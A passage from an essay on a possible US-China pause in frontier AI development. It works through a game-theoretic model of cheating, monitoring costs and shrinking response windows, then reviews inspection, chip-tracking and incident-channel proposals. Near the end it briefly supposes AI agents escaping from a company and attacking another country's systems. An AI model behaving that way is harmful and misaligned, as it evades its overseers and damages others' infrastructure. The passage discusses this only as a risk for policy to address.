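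0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

If the window is half as long, inspectors must make discoveries twice as often to keep that chance at 32%. Each country pays for this monitoring and will pay no more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
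| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The countries reach the limit, a window of 6.9 months, in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would outweigh the value of the pause to them.

A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but it is a low standard for something this dangerous, because a government that cheats anyway still escapes discovery about two times in three. Reducing its chance of escape to 10% would take six times as much monitoring even at the start, far more than the countries are willing to pay for in the example. A government that doubts its rival's calculations might therefore refuse an agreement that looks sound in the model.

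### A case of late detection

Suppose the follower begins a secret program in month 12. The leader then has 8.6 months before the follower catches up. If inspectors discover the program after five months and the leader needs two more to confirm the finding, decide and restart, the leader responds in month 19, about a month and a half before the follower would have caught up.

If the same thing happens in month 24, the window is only 5.7 months. The leader still responds after seven months, which is now more than a month too late, even though the inspectors were no slower and the visible gap between the countries was the same when the secret program began. An agreement guaranteeing discovery within ten months, for example, would have been adequate on its first day but useless a year later. The negotiators would have to shorten the deadline over time or plan an earlier restart.

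Cooperation also ends sooner if a country is slow to restart development after discovering a breach. If restarting takes one month, cooperation holds only until month 14.8. If it takes two, cooperation holds only until month 10.9, eight months less than with no delay. Governments could restart faster by deciding in advance what evidence would justify it. But Gan assumes that every reported breach is real, and a government that responds quickly to a false report could end the pause unnecessarily.

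### What the dates depend on

None of Gan's inputs is a measurement, and the dates change with them. The general result, that growing computing power shortens the response window, holds for a wide range of inputs.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
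| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | Month 19.1 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | Never begins |

Matched safety research makes pausing together safer and therefore more valuable. Both countries are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. When monitoring costs half as much, the limit is month 31.8 because the pause is due to end in month 36, and a program that starts after month 31.8 can't catch up before then.

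The last row is a reason not to rely on an agreement for the long term. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. The countries could then begin an agreement only if monitoring became cheaper, for example if its cost halved. A government that expects China to close the gap in chips has a reason to negotiate while its lead still gives it time to respond.

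The payoffs matter most. They are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but the risk in Gan's main scenario is 80%. With that scenario's risks, a leader that discovered cheating at the beginning would rather let the rival win than join the race. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little by pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately at the usual monitoring cost.

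So a negotiator should not plan around month 18.9. One of the AI Futures Project's own plans includes a five-year pause agreed between the US and China, which is longer than any period of cooperation in the table. Such a pause would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to stop the window from shrinking.

### Inspectors, chips and a warning channel

The simplest proposal is for American and Chinese inspectors to work inside frontier companies in each other's countries, as Choussat and Khoja (2026) suggest in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, and could question employees and visit data centers. Many companies already record this information for their own purposes. AI systems could search it for suspicious activity and pass the results to a human inspector.

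To find hidden projects, the two countries would compare the number of chips that manufacturers have sold with the number in declared data centers. They would also check satellite images and electricity use. Choussat and Khoja point to American and Russian inspectors, who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

AI research is harder to inspect than missiles because the same chips can switch from serving customers to training a model within hours. Inspectors would therefore need access to the work logs, which would also reveal how the companies build their models. If inspectors took that knowledge home, diffusion would speed up and the response window would shrink. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out this risk.

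Choussat and Khoja answer that foreign states can steal the secrets anyway. This argument is persuasive while security is poor, but less so if American companies use a slowdown to improve their security.

They also think that no new technology is necessary. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are less optimistic. They rated the readiness of the measures that a halt might need:

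| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacles | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, whistleblower channels |
| Medium: needs significant work | Auditors inside companies, security for model weights |
| Low: no working prototype | Hardware that reports its own location, automated auditors |

Choussat and Khoja rely mostly on measures in the first two rows, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. An agreement could probably start with low-tech inspection. The unfinished tools would matter more later, when inspectors would have only weeks to find a breach. Barnett and colleagues want countries to begin tracking chips soon because tracking will only get harder.

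They also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories produce them, and a rival can check fairly easily whether a factory has shut down. A moratorium would address the cause of Gan's shrinking window, because a secret program would no longer gain new chips each month. But it would be a much larger sacrifice than pausing research, since customers would get no additional computing power. Countries could also keep installing chips they had stockpiled.

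Governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026, the US and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models is involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

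IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise argue that verification could allow the two countries to cooperate on a wider range of risks. The incident channel could shorten the delay in detecting accidents, such as agents that escape from a company in one country and attack systems in the other. It would not help detect a secret advance, because a cheating government has no reason to report one.
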